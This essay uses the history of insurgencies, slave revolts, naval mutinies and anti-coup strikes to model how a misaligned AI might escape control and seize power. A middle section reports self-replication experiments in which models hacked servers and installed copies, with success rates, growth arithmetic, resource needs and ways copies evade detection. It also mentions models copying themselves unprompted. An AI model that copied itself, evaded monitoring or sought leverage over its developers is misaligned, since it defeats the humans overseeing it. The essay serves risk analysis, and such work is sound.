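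Uganda is not unusual in this respect. Lewis also collected data on 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015, and according to a review published by PRIO, only 32% of them appear in the Uppsala dataset. If a list with that coverage gave insurgents a success rate of 36%, and all the missing groups had failed, the true rate would be about 12%. RAND chose its cases differently, so this only illustrates how large the selection effect could be.

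New rebel groups are small and poorly armed, so even a weak state can destroy them once it knows who and where they are. Lewis argues that they most need local people to keep quiet. A few informers can be enough to destroy a group, and in the first months the rebels have little power to punish anyone who talks. So they try to win people over, often with small, easy victories that start rumours about their strength.

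The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), later notorious for massacres and for abducting roughly 25,000 children, began in 1988 as a small group with few weapons. It used songs and friendly conversation to persuade villagers not to report it. Correlates of War dates the start of its conflict to 1993, five years after the group formed.

Lewis also found that rumours favourable to the rebels spread better where most people belonged to one ethnic group, because kinship networks there carried them further. Groups that formed in more mixed areas were more likely to have informers among their neighbours.

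The AI attempts that the public hears about may likewise be the ones that have already survived the most dangerous stage.

### What keeps scattered rebels alive

Rebels who survive the first months need a steady supply of recruits, weapons, money, information and places to hide. In the 59 conflicts that Paul and colleagues compared, all 28 governments that won had substantially reduced this supply. Only two of the governments that lost had done so.

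Cutting off the rebels' supplies mattered more than winning popular support. Governments won 12 of the 14 conflicts in which they cut off supplies but the rebels kept their popular support. Governments lost all three conflicts in which most people supported them but the rebels kept getting supplies, for example from abroad. These results probably exaggerate the effect of cutting supplies, because a group that is losing for other reasons will also find it harder to attract recruits and money.

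Foreign sponsors make a large difference. Connable and Libicki found that insurgents with a state sponsor won twice as often as they lost, while those whose sponsor abandoned them lost four times as often as they won. Some sponsors may have left because they saw defeat coming, so their withdrawal may not have caused all of those losses.

Foreign troops helped governments less. In The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013), Paul reports that governments with such help won 14 of 28 conflicts, while the other governments in the study won 14 of 31.

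Insurgents also win more often when they have sanctuary, a safe place to train and recover. In Connable and Libicki's data, insurgents with sanctuary won 23 of 52 conflicts, and those without it won 3 of 22. These 74 conflicts probably include some mixed outcomes, because only 54 had a clear winner. Sanctuary helped only when the host country offered it willingly. Insurgents who hid in a country that was too weak to expel them did no better than average, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the host's active support.

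How a group organises itself affects whether it wins or merely survives. Connable and Libicki classified 88 of the insurgencies by structure.

| Structure | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed outcome or still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Partly both | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Network | 3 | 7 | 14 |

Insurgencies organized as networks seldom won, but more than half of them avoided a clear defeat. A network can lose one cell and keep the rest, but it has trouble gathering its forces for a decisive campaign. Networks may also seldom win because they were weak to begin with, since a group that can't enforce a hierarchy has to operate as a network.

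Organising as a network doesn't always protect insurgents. The Tupamaros of Uruguay organised themselves in columns of 30 to 50 people, divided into cells of 5 to 10. In theory, one surviving column could have rebuilt the movement. The security services still crushed it in a fairly short campaign and imprisoned most of its leaders.

A defeated insurgency can return in a more scattered form, as happened in southern Thailand. Two hierarchical groups fought the government from the 1960s and formed a loose coalition in the 1980s. Thailand then persuaded Malaysia to stop sheltering them, and within a few years they were no longer serious military organisations. The insurgency started again in about 2001, this time as independent cells. Connable and Libicki thought the new insurgency was unlikely to achieve much more than continuing chaos unless it developed a central command.

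But a central command and a regular army give the government something to attack. The Greek communists were defeated after they organised as a conventional army and fought open battles, although they had also lost their sanctuary in Yugoslavia. Paul and colleagues add that no government won unless it could force the rebels to fight as guerrillas. Being scattered protects rebels, but it often also means they are too weak to fight in the open.

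### The Tamil Tigers

The Tamil Tigers, who began an effective campaign for a separate state in Sri Lanka in about 1983, had nearly everything that keeps an insurgency alive. They had followers among the country's Tamil minority (about 15% of the population), supporters abroad and a refuge among Tamils in India. They also had a strict hierarchy under an unquestioned leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran.

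Peace talks failed in 1985, 1987 and 1994. By 2002 the government had accepted many of the Tigers' demands, including self-rule in part of the north. The Tigers held territory, had a sizeable army and seemed close to a lasting partial victory, but they kept attacking. The Sri Lankan army recovered and reorganised, and by 2007 it had begun a sustained offensive. In 2009 it destroyed the Tigers' forces, and Prabhakaran died.

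The Tigers were partly successful for years but never gained control of the whole island, and their success left them with land and an army to defend. The LRA has not attacked inside Uganda since 2005, but remnants have survived and occasionally reappeared in the remote jungles of neighbouring countries, where they are hard to find and pose little danger to the Ugandan state.

### An AI system on many computers

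A misaligned AI system that had copied itself to many computers would be organised much like a network of rebel cells. Any surviving copy might start spreading again, so defenders would have to find them all. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a test of self-replication, defines it as making a working copy that can also persist and spread across different computing environments.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether models could do this by breaking into other machines. They told each model to hack a server, steal its login details and install a working AI model there. The target was easy because it had one simple security flaw, no other defences and the right hardware, and the model knew its address.

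Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. These models had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they installed a freely available model called Qwen instead. A smaller version of Qwen copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

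A little arithmetic shows when such a population would grow. If each copy attacks n suitable computers before defenders remove it, and each attack succeeds with probability s, it leaves ns new copies on average. The population grows if

ns > 1.

Each copy would need at least 17 targets at a success rate of 6%, four at 33% and two at 81%. Time would not be the main limit, because each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite found that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

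Air and colleagues think the main limit is finding enough suitable computers that a model can reach and break into. The success rates would also be lower against well-defended machines, although the 2026 incidents described earlier show that models can break into real organisations.

**Hardware.** The smaller Qwen models run on a single A100, a specialised chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and could fit on the best consumer graphics cards. The most capable systems may need far more hardware, and would first have to steal or recreate their own weights. A system might therefore have to choose between spreading widely as a weaker model and keeping its full abilities at a few large sites, which are easier to find.

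A hacked computer is also a poor sanctuary, because its owner will remove the system if they discover it. In Lewis's terms, discovery doesn't require an informer, because large file transfers and unusual use of chips reveal the system. The larger Qwen model's weights alone take up about 119 gigabytes. However, such transfers are routine in AI data centres, and the copies in the experiment used several different methods, which would make them harder to recognise.

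**Money.** An AI system with an income could rent computers instead of hacking them. At the prices above, one A100 costs about $9,000 to $18,000 a year, so running a thousand copies of a small model would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. A successful cybercriminal might earn that much, but the system would also need accounts that banks and cloud companies did not close. RepliBench, an earlier set of tests described by Air and colleagues, covered obtaining resources, stealing model weights, installing them and staying in place. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at least half the time on 15 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task when allowed ten tries at each. But RepliBench tested the steps separately, and a real system would have to complete them all and keep paying for its computers.

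People run the power stations, repair the data centres and make new chips, so to govern, an AI system would need their help or robots that could replace them. Hidden copies of the system could steal and sabotage for years without being able to run a country. A state or criminal group could change this by deliberately hosting the system and providing hardware, money and workers, much as a foreign sponsor does for insurgents. But other governments could then put pressure on the host, as Thailand did when it persuaded Malaysia to stop sheltering the rebels.

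A system that can spread may not try to. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But they cite another study in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves while managing a group of computers under pressure.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a similar test, in which a model has to keep a service running under heavy load and its instructions never mention copying. Starting extra copies of a program is a normal way to handle heavy load, so this behaviour alone is weak evidence that a model has a goal of surviving or escaping. But it does show that a model might start to spread to complete an ordinary task, without any plan to seize power.

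## What happened when enslaved people and sailors rose against those who controlled them?

Enslaved people and sailors, unlike insurgents who can hide from the government, had to plan a revolt while the people they meant to overthrow were watching them. They risked flogging, sale or death if anyone became suspicious, but their controllers also depended on their work. An AI system on its developer's computers resembles a sailor under a captain because the developer can shut it down but would then lose its valuable work. Most slave revolts failed. The main exceptions were revolts by people who already had weapons or whose controllers were fighting each other.

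The comparison with AI concerns only how some agents keep others under control and how that control breaks down. It does not extend to the morality of revolt, because enslaved people were right to resist, nobody had a right to their obedience, and the defeat of a slave revolt was a tragedy. Most of the written evidence comes from people who profited from slavery. In *Insuring the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, Pearson and Richardson found that merchants and insurers classed captives as perishable goods and treated deaths in a revolt much like the loss of livestock that panicked in a storm.

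### Revolts on slave ships

The historian David Richardson studied records of more than 27,000 slaving voyages. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*, he found 392 shipboard revolts between about 1650 and 1860, and 93 attacks by people from the shore. That is about one recorded revolt for every 70 voyages. But the records have gaps, and Richardson estimates that up to 10% of eighteenth-century ships may have had a revolt.

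Those gaps probably explain why published figures differ so much. PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* reports revolts on about 2% of voyages. According to a summary of *The Costs of Coercion* (Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson, 2001), 8.6% of the ships that returned to the French port of Nantes had experienced a revolt or an attack. The Nantes figure includes attacks from outside but leaves out ships that never came back, some of which captives may have seized.

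Very few captives got home. Almost all revolts ended with the rebels dead or recaptured, and even when a ship got back to Africa, local slave traders often seized the people on board and sold them again. Pearson and Richardson cite an average of 25 captives killed per revolt. A few massacres raise that average, and in 37% of revolts five or fewer captives died.

Captives who seized a ship still needed somewhere safe to go and someone who could get them there. On the *Misericordia* in 1532, 109 captives killed almost the entire crew, but National Museums Liverpool's *Kofi* says they probably didn't know how to sail, and the ship was almost certainly lost at sea. In 1729, captives on the *Clare* drove off the crew close to the African coast and landed as free people, according to Slavery and Remembrance. In 1841, rebels on the American ship *Creole* kept an officer alive to navigate and made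 him take them to the Bahamas, where Britain had already abolished slavery. Most of the captives on board went free.

Revolts were more common on ships with fewer captives, even though a larger group could overpower the crew more easily. *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?* (Marcum and Skarbek, 2014) explains this as a free-rider problem. Everyone on board would gain from a successful revolt, but those who took part risked torture and death, so each captive had a reason to leave the fighting to others. In a small group, people could see who was holding back. Captains made cooperation harder by buying captives from different regions, who often had no common language.

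Another explanation, from *The Costs of Coercion*, is that ships with fewer men had more revolts partly because crews thought women were weak and docile. They restricted women less and often kept them near the weapons store, where the women could get weapons for the rebels. If this is right, crews gave the best access to the people they had wrongly judged harmless. A developer could make the same mistake with an AI system that had always seemed cooperative.

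Captives' origins mattered too. Upper Guinea, in West Africa, supplied about 10% of captives but accounted for 40% of revolts, while the Congo and Angola supplied nearly half of captives and accounted for 10% of revolts. Revolts per captive were about twenty times as frequent for Upper Guinea.

Revolts usually failed, but they made the slave trade more expensive because traders took precautions such as doubling the size of their crews. Richardson estimates that the extra cost saved about 600,000 people from being shipped during the long eighteenth century, or roughly one for every ten who were shipped.

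Insurers usually paid for captives killed in a revolt only if the losses exceeded 10% of the value of the ship and its cargo. On a £6,000 policy that valued each captive at £30, they paid nothing until twenty had died, and most revolts killed fewer than that. Owners therefore bore most of these losses themselves and had a strong reason to pay for more guards.

### Mutiny in the Royal Navy

Historians who study only revolts can't tell which conditions set the rebels apart, because people who never rebelled may have lived under the same ones. Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood (2015), in *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion*, avoided this problem by comparing 62 mutinies on British warships between 1740 and 1820 with a random sample of ships that had none, totaling 179 ship-years (a ship-year is one ship observed for one year). They counted a mutiny only if the crew seized the ship or completely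 stopped its work, and they left out the fleet mutinies of 1797, in which crews influenced each other.

Sickness was the strongest predictor of mutiny in the navy, and was about three times as common on ships that mutinied. Low real wages and heavy flogging also raised the risk. The results also imply that, other things being equal, the odds of mutiny were about seven times as high on ships that had cut rations, and five or six times as high after an accident at sea. Crowding, foreign service and the share of men forced into the navy made no measurable difference.

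Hechter and colleagues conclude that sailors put up with hardships they expected but rebelled when their officers failed them in unexpected ways. Moderate flogging was part of the job, but once flogging was already heavy, each further increase made mutiny more likely. An outbreak of fever or a cut in rations affected the whole crew at once, so each man could guess that the others were angry too. This would have made it easier to coordinate, much as a public broadcast does in a coup. A sailor who expected to die of fever also had less to lose by rebelling.

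Marines, the soldiers who provided security on board, seem to have done little to prevent mutinies. Ships with a larger share of them were no less likely to mutiny. Ships sailing with a fleet were more likely to mutiny than ships sailing alone, and about 65% of the mutinies took place in harbours or anchorages, within easy reach of the authorities. This makes sense because most mutineers wanted to bargain. In 45 of the 62 cases they were in effect on strike, and in the other 17 they seized the ship in the hope of escaping the navy.

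Mutineers achieved at least one of their stated aims in about half of the cases. But in more than two-thirds, the navy hanged some of those it convicted or punished them severely, usually with hundreds of lashes. The success rate covers only crews that had already stopped the ship, so it leaves out plots that officers discovered earlier. A pay rise or the removal of a cruel captain is also a much smaller aim than control of a country.

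The mutineers had bargaining power because the navy needed skilled sailors. About 80% of the 199 men the authorities named as leaders were petty officers or able seamen, ranks that made up only about half of the crews. The navy relied on these experienced men to keep order day to day, and other sailors trusted them when order broke down.

Mutineers also found ways to discourage betrayal. Some signed letters of protest in a circle, so that nobody could tell who had signed first. Others swore secret oaths. The navy could hang a man for taking such an oath, so anyone who had sworn was already in danger and had less reason to back out. On the *Culloden* in 1794, the plotters swore in as many men as they could, and some kept their oaths even on trial. Hechter and colleagues found letters or oaths in more than half of the mutinies.

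### How plots leaked

Plotters spread over several towns could not keep an eye on each other as men on the same ship could. In 1800 Gabriel, an enslaved blacksmith who could read and write, planned to capture Richmond, the capital of Virginia. *Gabriel's Conspiracy and the Election of 1800* (Egerton, 1990) describes how Gabriel began with other skilled workers who could move about freely, and avoided anyone close to their owner. Recruiters travelled as far as Charlottesville, 65 miles away, and a black mail carrier took messages between the towns. The rebels planned to attack the state capitol, the arms store and the prison, and to hold the governor, James Monroe, hostage.

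By the summer, hundreds of people knew of the plan, according to Library of Virginia's *Gabriel's Conspiracy*. If n people know a secret and each has the same independent chance q of revealing it, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each of 300 people had a 1% chance of talking, the plot would stay secret only about 5% of the time. For an even chance of secrecy, each person's chance of talking could be no more than about 1 in 430. This is a rough guide because people influence each other, but it shows why plotters who need large numbers are so exposed.

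On 30 August, the night planned for the attack, a storm washed away bridges and cut the rebels off from the city. Gabriel put off the attack until the next night. But two enslaved men, Pharaoh and Tom, had already told Mosby Sheppard, whose family owned them, about the plan, and Sheppard warned Monroe. At almost the same time, an enslaved man in Petersburg told his owner. Monroe called out the militia. Ben Woolfolk, a minor recruiter, then agreed to testify in return for a pardon. The leaders had told junior members very little, but Woolfolk had seen a list of names. Virginia executed 26 people, according to the Historical Marker Database, and Gabriel was the last.

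Gabriel had tried to deter informers. In Encyclopedia Virginia's *Testimony in the Trial of Gabriel (October 6, 1800)*, a witness describes how he and others chased some men who had threatened to talk, intending to kill them, but the men denied making the threat when the group caught up with them. Under a law published in Encyclopedia Virginia as *An ACT to purchase Pharoah and Tom* (1801), Virginia bought the two informers and gave them the freedom that the plot could offer only if it succeeded.

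The storm makes it hard to say how much the informers mattered, because without the rain Monroe would have had only a few hours to prepare. In *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), the historian Eugene Genovese gives luck a large role in slave revolts and warns that models can only improve our understanding of the probabilities.

Historians disagree about whether there was a plot in the Vesey affair of 1822. The authorities in Charleston, South Carolina, charged 131 black men and executed 35, including Denmark Vesey, a free carpenter. In the usual account, a recruiter named William Paul spoke to an enslaved cook, who told his owner. *Denmark Vesey Trial* reports that Paul described the plan after a week of solitary confinement and physical abuse. Another enslaved man, George Wilson, then made undercover inquiries and reported that the plot was real.

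Johnson (2001) argues that historians have trusted the court's records too much. In Johnson's view, the authorities obtained the testimony through beatings and threats of execution, and Vesey had not planned a revolt. According to The Nation's *Denmark Vesey*, Johnson thinks Charleston's mayor used the alleged plot to discredit the state's governor. The governor had complained that the court met in secret and didn't let the accused hear the witnesses against them.

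The historians Douglas Egerton and Robert Paquette reply that the plot was real, and *Foreshadowing Vesey* notes the weight they give to confessions men made after being convicted. A more recent book by the historian James Spady takes a position in between. Spady accepts that there was a conspiracy but thinks the court was wrong to treat Vesey as the sole leader, according to Charleston City Paper's *A new book argues Denmark Vesey was not the sole leader* (2025).

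This dispute is a good reason not to count the Vesey affair as a foiled revolt when estimating a base rate. It also shows a weakness of relying on informers. Frightened officials who reward accusations and punish silence may hear about plots whether or not any exist. The same could happen with AI systems, if they would inform on each other at all.

### Haiti, 1791 to 1804

The revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue destroyed slavery there and created the independent state of Haiti. The colony had roughly 500,000 enslaved people, about nine-tenths of its population, along with about 30,000 white people and nearly as many free people of colour, some of whom owned slaves. Jamaica had a similar proportion of enslaved people, but the British defeated every large slave revolt there. In 1595, more than half of the enslaved population of the Portuguese island of São Tomé joined a rising that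 lasted only three weeks, according to Literary Hub's *How Indigenous West African Communities Resisted the European Slave Trade*.

Saint-Domingue's rulers were unusually divided. The French Revolution had split the white colonists, and free people of colour were fighting them for equal rights. The revolt began in August 1791 and spread across the northern plantations within days. Some planters had been warned about a week earlier, when captured rebels described the plan, but most owners didn't believe it.

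The rebels might still have lost if France had been able to concentrate on them. In 1793 France went to war with Britain and Spain, and both invaded the colony. Spain recruited and armed rebel leaders, including Toussaint Louverture. The French commissioners, who badly needed soldiers, abolished slavery in the colony that year, and the government in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies in 1794. Louverture then changed sides and fought for France. The rebels gained weapons, military experience and legal freedom because the warring empires valued them as allies.

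Many of the formerly enslaved had been soldiers in Africa, and Louverture built a disciplined army that could also fight as guerrillas. Disease was also a major reason their enemies lost. Britain lost more than half of the roughly 20,000 soldiers it sent, mostly to yellow fever and malaria, and withdrew in 1798.

Napoleon sent a new army in 1802 to take back control. The army captured Louverture by a trick, and several of his generals joined the French. They turned against France again after hearing that it was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, another French colony. Most of the more than 30,000 French soldiers died, and a new war with Britain cut off the army's supplies. The last French troops in the west of the island surrendered in late 1803, and Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

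We can't say which of these causes was decisive, because they worked together. But the army that defeated Napoleon's soldiers had existed for years and no longer lived under its masters' watch. If the revolt is a guide to AI, the greatest danger may come after a first partial success, when rival governments or companies see an escaped system as a useful ally.

### Jamaica's Maroons and Egypt's Mamluks

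A partial success doesn't always lead to a larger one. Jamaica's Maroons were communities of people who had escaped slavery and their descendants, living in mountains that British troops found very hard to search. After about a decade of war, the British signed treaties with the two main groups in 1739, recognising the Maroons' freedom and giving them land. In return, the Maroons agreed to hand over new runaways and help put down slave revolts. In 1760 they helped to defeat Tacky's revolt, one of the largest in the island's history.

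The treaties lasted because each side preferred them to more fighting. The Maroons were too few to take the island, and the British gained allies against the far larger enslaved population. This is some evidence against Carlsmith's doubt that a confined AI system would stay confined. But the Maroons mainly wanted to live freely in their own territory, and their numbers grew slowly. An AI system with larger ambitions, or one that could copy itself quickly, would have more reason to break such an agreement. The peace also failed for one Maroon town, which went to war with the British in 1795. The British deported most of its people the following year.

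The Mamluks, slave soldiers in Egypt, took over the state. Rulers bought them as boys or young men, trained them for years and usually freed them when their training ended. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub relied on them because they had no families or local allies in Egypt and seemed to owe everything to him. He quartered an elite regiment of up to a thousand on an island in the Nile.

Al-Salih died in 1249, while a French crusade was invading Egypt. The Mamluks played a leading part in defeating the crusaders, but the new sultan, Turanshah, began to promote his own followers instead of them. The Mamluks killed him in May 1250. Al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had once been enslaved herself, ruled briefly before a Mamluk commander became sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

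The Mamluks were already armed and close to the ruler, like the presidential guard that seized power in Niger in 2023, so they didn't need to steal weapons or recruit a large part of the population. Al-Salih had bought them for their loyalty, but they weren't loyal to his son. When the son became ruler and threatened to replace them, doing nothing became a much worse option, and they acted.

### What separated success from failure

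We can't infer from these cases how often revolts succeed, since Haiti and the Mamluks are famous because they won. According to the publisher's description of *Atlantic History in 15 Slave Revolts* (2026), enslaved people rarely attempted collective revolts. But the cases suggest which conditions matter most.

Larger groups were not reliably more likely to revolt or to succeed. São Tomé's rebels failed despite having far more people than the Mamluks, who succeeded, and on slave ships smaller groups revolted more often. Access to weapons mattered more. Most captives on ships had to reach the weapons before the crew could react, while the Mamluks were soldiers and already carried theirs.

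Divisions among the controllers and support from free allies also helped rebels. In 1728, enslaved workers joined free labourers and local traders in an attack on the British fort at Bunce Island, in what is now Sierra Leone. Local rulers supported them, and according to *The Bunce Island Attack of 1728*, the attackers drove out the Royal African Company for good.

Informers were most dangerous before a revolt began. Betrayal could end a plot like Gabriel's in a day, but once thousands of people were fighting openly in Saint-Domingue, the authorities needed an army to stop them.

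Commanders depended on sailors' labor, so sailors could stop a warship by refusing to work, but this won them concessions rather than command of the navy. Dependence was more dangerous when it led rulers to arm the people they relied on, as al-Salih did with the Mamluks and France and Spain did in Saint-Domingue. An AI system that writes routine software has some of a sailor's bargaining power, while one that a government trusts to run its weapons or guard its networks is in a position more like the Mamluks'.

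## Can people stop a usurper by refusing to work for it?

People who have just seized a country are more vulnerable to a strike than the Royal Navy was, because they have not yet secured the offices, money and services that a government needs. Mass non-cooperation ended a coup in Germany within five days in 1920, but failed to dislodge the army in Myanmar after its 2021 coup. The outcome depends largely on how badly the usurper needs the people who refuse to work, and an AI system's needs may change quickly.

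### The theory

The best-known theory of non-cooperation comes from the American political scientist Gene Sharp. As Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, puts it, rulers have no power of their own and must get it from the society they govern. Sharp lists six sources:

- authority, meaning people's belief that the ruler has a right to command
- the number of people who obey and help
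- their skills and knowledge
- habits of obedience and shared beliefs
- material resources, such as money and transport
- the ability to punish.

Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, calls this a consent theory of power.

Sharp argues that even rulers who punish disobedience depend on cooperation, because they need police and soldiers to carry out the punishment, and those police and soldiers can refuse too. Punishment may make a frightened population obey a ruler it hates, but it fails if people would rather suffer than give in.

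A determined population can still lose. According to Sharp, refusal weakens rulers in proportion to how many people and institutions take part and how much the rulers depend on them. A ruler who can get everything he needs from a loyal tenth of the population may survive the hostility of the rest. Sharp also thinks people need unions, churches, parties or local governments through which to act together, because a ruler can deal with isolated opponents one by one.

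*Civil Resistance Against Coups* (Zunes 2017) applies the theory to the hours and days after a coup. The plotters may hold the ministries without being able to govern from them, so they are easier to defeat than an established dictator. But their opponents have had no time to organise and must improvise much of their resistance.

### Berlin, March 1920

The Kapp Putsch is the classic case. In early 1920 the German government ordered the Freikorps, volunteer units largely of former soldiers, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, refused to accept the order and plotted with Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia. On the night of 12 March, Lüttwitz sent a Freikorps brigade of 5,000 men towards Berlin.

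The defence minister, Gustav Noske, asked his generals to resist, and nearly all refused. General Hans von Seeckt told him that the German army does not shoot at the German army. Noske was willing to ambush the rebels with a single company and some machine guns, but the cabinet decided to leave Berlin and organise resistance from elsewhere. Arnold Brecht, a senior official at the Chancellery, described that night in his memoirs, reprinted by German History in Documents and Images as *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)*.

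On Saturday 13 March, Kapp declared himself chancellor. Brecht had already put the Chancellery's official stamps in his overcoat pocket so that Kapp could not use them on his decrees. He had also given the press a call for a general strike in the name of the Social Democratic ministers. A man accompanied by two soldiers with hand grenades asked Brecht to work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht said he knew only Chancellor Bauer, and walked out with the stamps.

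Michael Schneider's *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (2021) describes how the strike grew. The main union federation backed the call that afternoon. On Sunday the strike took hold in Berlin, and the Communist Party, which had at first refused to help a government it detested, changed its mind. On Monday the strike spread across the country and the Christian unions joined. Twelve million people, about one German in five, stopped work. Trains and trams stopped, and nobody delivered the post, connected telephone calls or printed newspapers. Berlin also lost its electricity, gas and water, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch*. The central bank refused to pay Kapp's soldiers, and Zunes adds that the plotters could not find secretaries to type their memos. On Tuesday the civil servants' federation gave its support, although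 many of its members had already stopped work.

Kapp offered the unions a share in his government. When they turned him down, he threatened to shoot strike leaders and pickets, and his soldiers fired on strikers in several places. The strike held, and on Wednesday 17 March the plotters gave up. Bystanders booed the brigade as it left Berlin the next day, and the soldiers fired machine guns into the crowd, killing 12 people.

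Brecht gives equal credit to the plotters' poor preparation, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most senior officials in the ministries. That seems fairer than crediting the strike alone. Officials in the eastern provinces went over to Kapp in significant numbers, so the refusal was far from complete. The army also mattered at the end, because Lüttwitz tried to hold on as a military dictator until his own commanders deserted him. Many officers had been waiting to see who would win, and a government that couldn't pay its soldiers or keep the electricity on was unattractive to them.

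The victory did not make the republic safe. The unions stayed on strike until 23 March to demand reforms, but the government kept few of its promises, and the courts convicted only one of the plotters. When Hitler became chancellor in 1933, the unions did not repeat the strike. Schneider blames mass unemployment, deep divisions in the labour movement and their opponents' huge following. According to Brecht, it was also much less clear whom a loyal official should obey, because the president himself had appointed Hitler, whereas Kapp had attacked the constitutional president.

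Employers can replace strikers more easily when many people are looking for work, and machines that can do the strikers' jobs could also make them easier to replace. If power passed to an AI gradually or by apparently lawful means, people would also have no obvious moment to stop work.

### Algiers, Bangkok, Yangon and Seoul

When French generals attempted a coup in 1961, soldiers' refusal to obey them mattered more than the strike by workers in France. The generals seized Algiers on the night of 21 April to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algeria's independence, and they meant to take Paris next. France had about half a million soldiers in Algeria, more than half of its armed forces. On 23 April de Gaulle appealed to the nation to resist, and conscripts in Algeria heard him on their transistor radios. Ten million workers in France joined a one-hour strike the next day.

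According to Zunes, most conscripts stayed in their barracks. Mid-ranking officers deliberately lost the plotters' orders, and loyal pilots flew more than half of the fighter and transport planes back to France. By the evening of 25 April the coup had collapsed.

The left and de Gaulle both claimed the credit, according to civilresistance.info's summary of a history by John Talbott. A one-hour strike in France deprived the generals in Algeria of almost nothing, although it warned them what to expect if they crossed the Mediterranean. The conscripts and pilots deprived them of the troops and planes they needed. The army commanders in two other Algerian cities, Oran and Constantine, had also refused to join, so the coup was already in trouble for ordinary military reasons.

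The political scientist Adam Roberts discussed Berlin and Algiers together in a 1975 article, and later writers usually add Moscow in 1991. The same examples recur because there are few to choose from. Zunes finds no popular reversal of an established coup between 1920 and the late 1970s, and a little over a dozen attempts at one since, some of which failed, as in Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012. Organised mass resistance is unusual compared with the hundreds of coup attempts since 1950. We also can't get a reliable success rate from these cases, because writers chose them mainly for being instructive.

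A usurper who survives the first few weeks may still be vulnerable. Thailand's generals took power in February 1991, but mass resistance began only in 1992, when their army chief became prime minister. Taxi drivers refused to carry soldiers, customers withdrew their money from military-controlled banks, and much of the business community joined in. Soldiers shot into crowds of unarmed protesters, but the prime minister resigned on 24 May. The army seized power again in 2006 and 2014.

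Mass strikes didn't force Myanmar's army to give up power. The army overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021, and within days doctors and nurses in state hospitals stopped work. Teachers, railway workers, bank staff and civil servants followed, and much of the banking system came to a halt. The army killed hundreds of protesters in the first two months, dismissed strikers and evicted some of them from government housing. Many of its opponents took up arms, and it later lost large parts of the country to armed groups, but it kept the capital and the biggest cities.

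Sharp's theory can account for this. Myanmar's army had its own companies and took control of the state's income from gas exports. Many soldiers lived with their families on separate bases, and the army ran its own schools and hospitals. Strikes ruined public services, but this mostly affected civilians. The army depended on its soldiers, and although thousands deserted, most units stayed together.

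South Korea's 2024 auto-coup, an attempt by a president already in office to seize more power, failed before a general strike could have begun. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered outside, staff barricaded the doors with furniture, and some legislators climbed over the fence to get in. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

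The constitution required the president to comply with such a vote, so everyone, including the soldiers, could tell which side the law supported. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and one commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the legislators out. Crowds also physically obstructed the soldiers, as they had in Turkey in 2016, which counts against Singh's doubts about street protest. However, a crowd and a vote cannot stop every army, because some soldiers, like Myanmar's, are willing to shoot.

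### How often do nonviolent campaigns win?

Political scientists have counted resistance campaigns much more thoroughly than resistance to coups. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared over 100 nonviolent campaigns with over 200 violent ones, mostly from the twentieth century. According to the biographical article *Erica Chenoweth*, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

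*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extends the count to 2019, covering 628 campaigns to remove a government or win independence, of which 565 had ended.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Armed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth explains the gap by arguing that nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, so more participants have friends or relatives among the police, officials and business owners the ruler relies on. But the gap may also arise because people choose peaceful methods when they think the regime is likely to give way, and take up arms when nothing else seems possible. Chenoweth reports that the gap remains after allowing for the regime's type, military capacity and use of repression.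 That makes the second explanation less likely, though it doesn't rule out unmeasured differences.

Critics have also questioned how the researchers sorted the campaigns. A campaign counts as nonviolent if it relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods, so it can still involve a good deal of disorder. Zunes's own account of Thailand in 1992 mentions arson and rioting. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley have shown that stone-throwing and riots accompanied many supposedly peaceful transitions to democracy, and Alexei Anisin argues that nonviolent campaigns compare much less favourably with violent ones if such cases form a separate category. Small movements that failed early are also likely to be missing from the data, as with Uganda's rebel groups. These criticisms weaken the claim that nonviolence itself causes success more than they weaken the claim that wide participation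 does.

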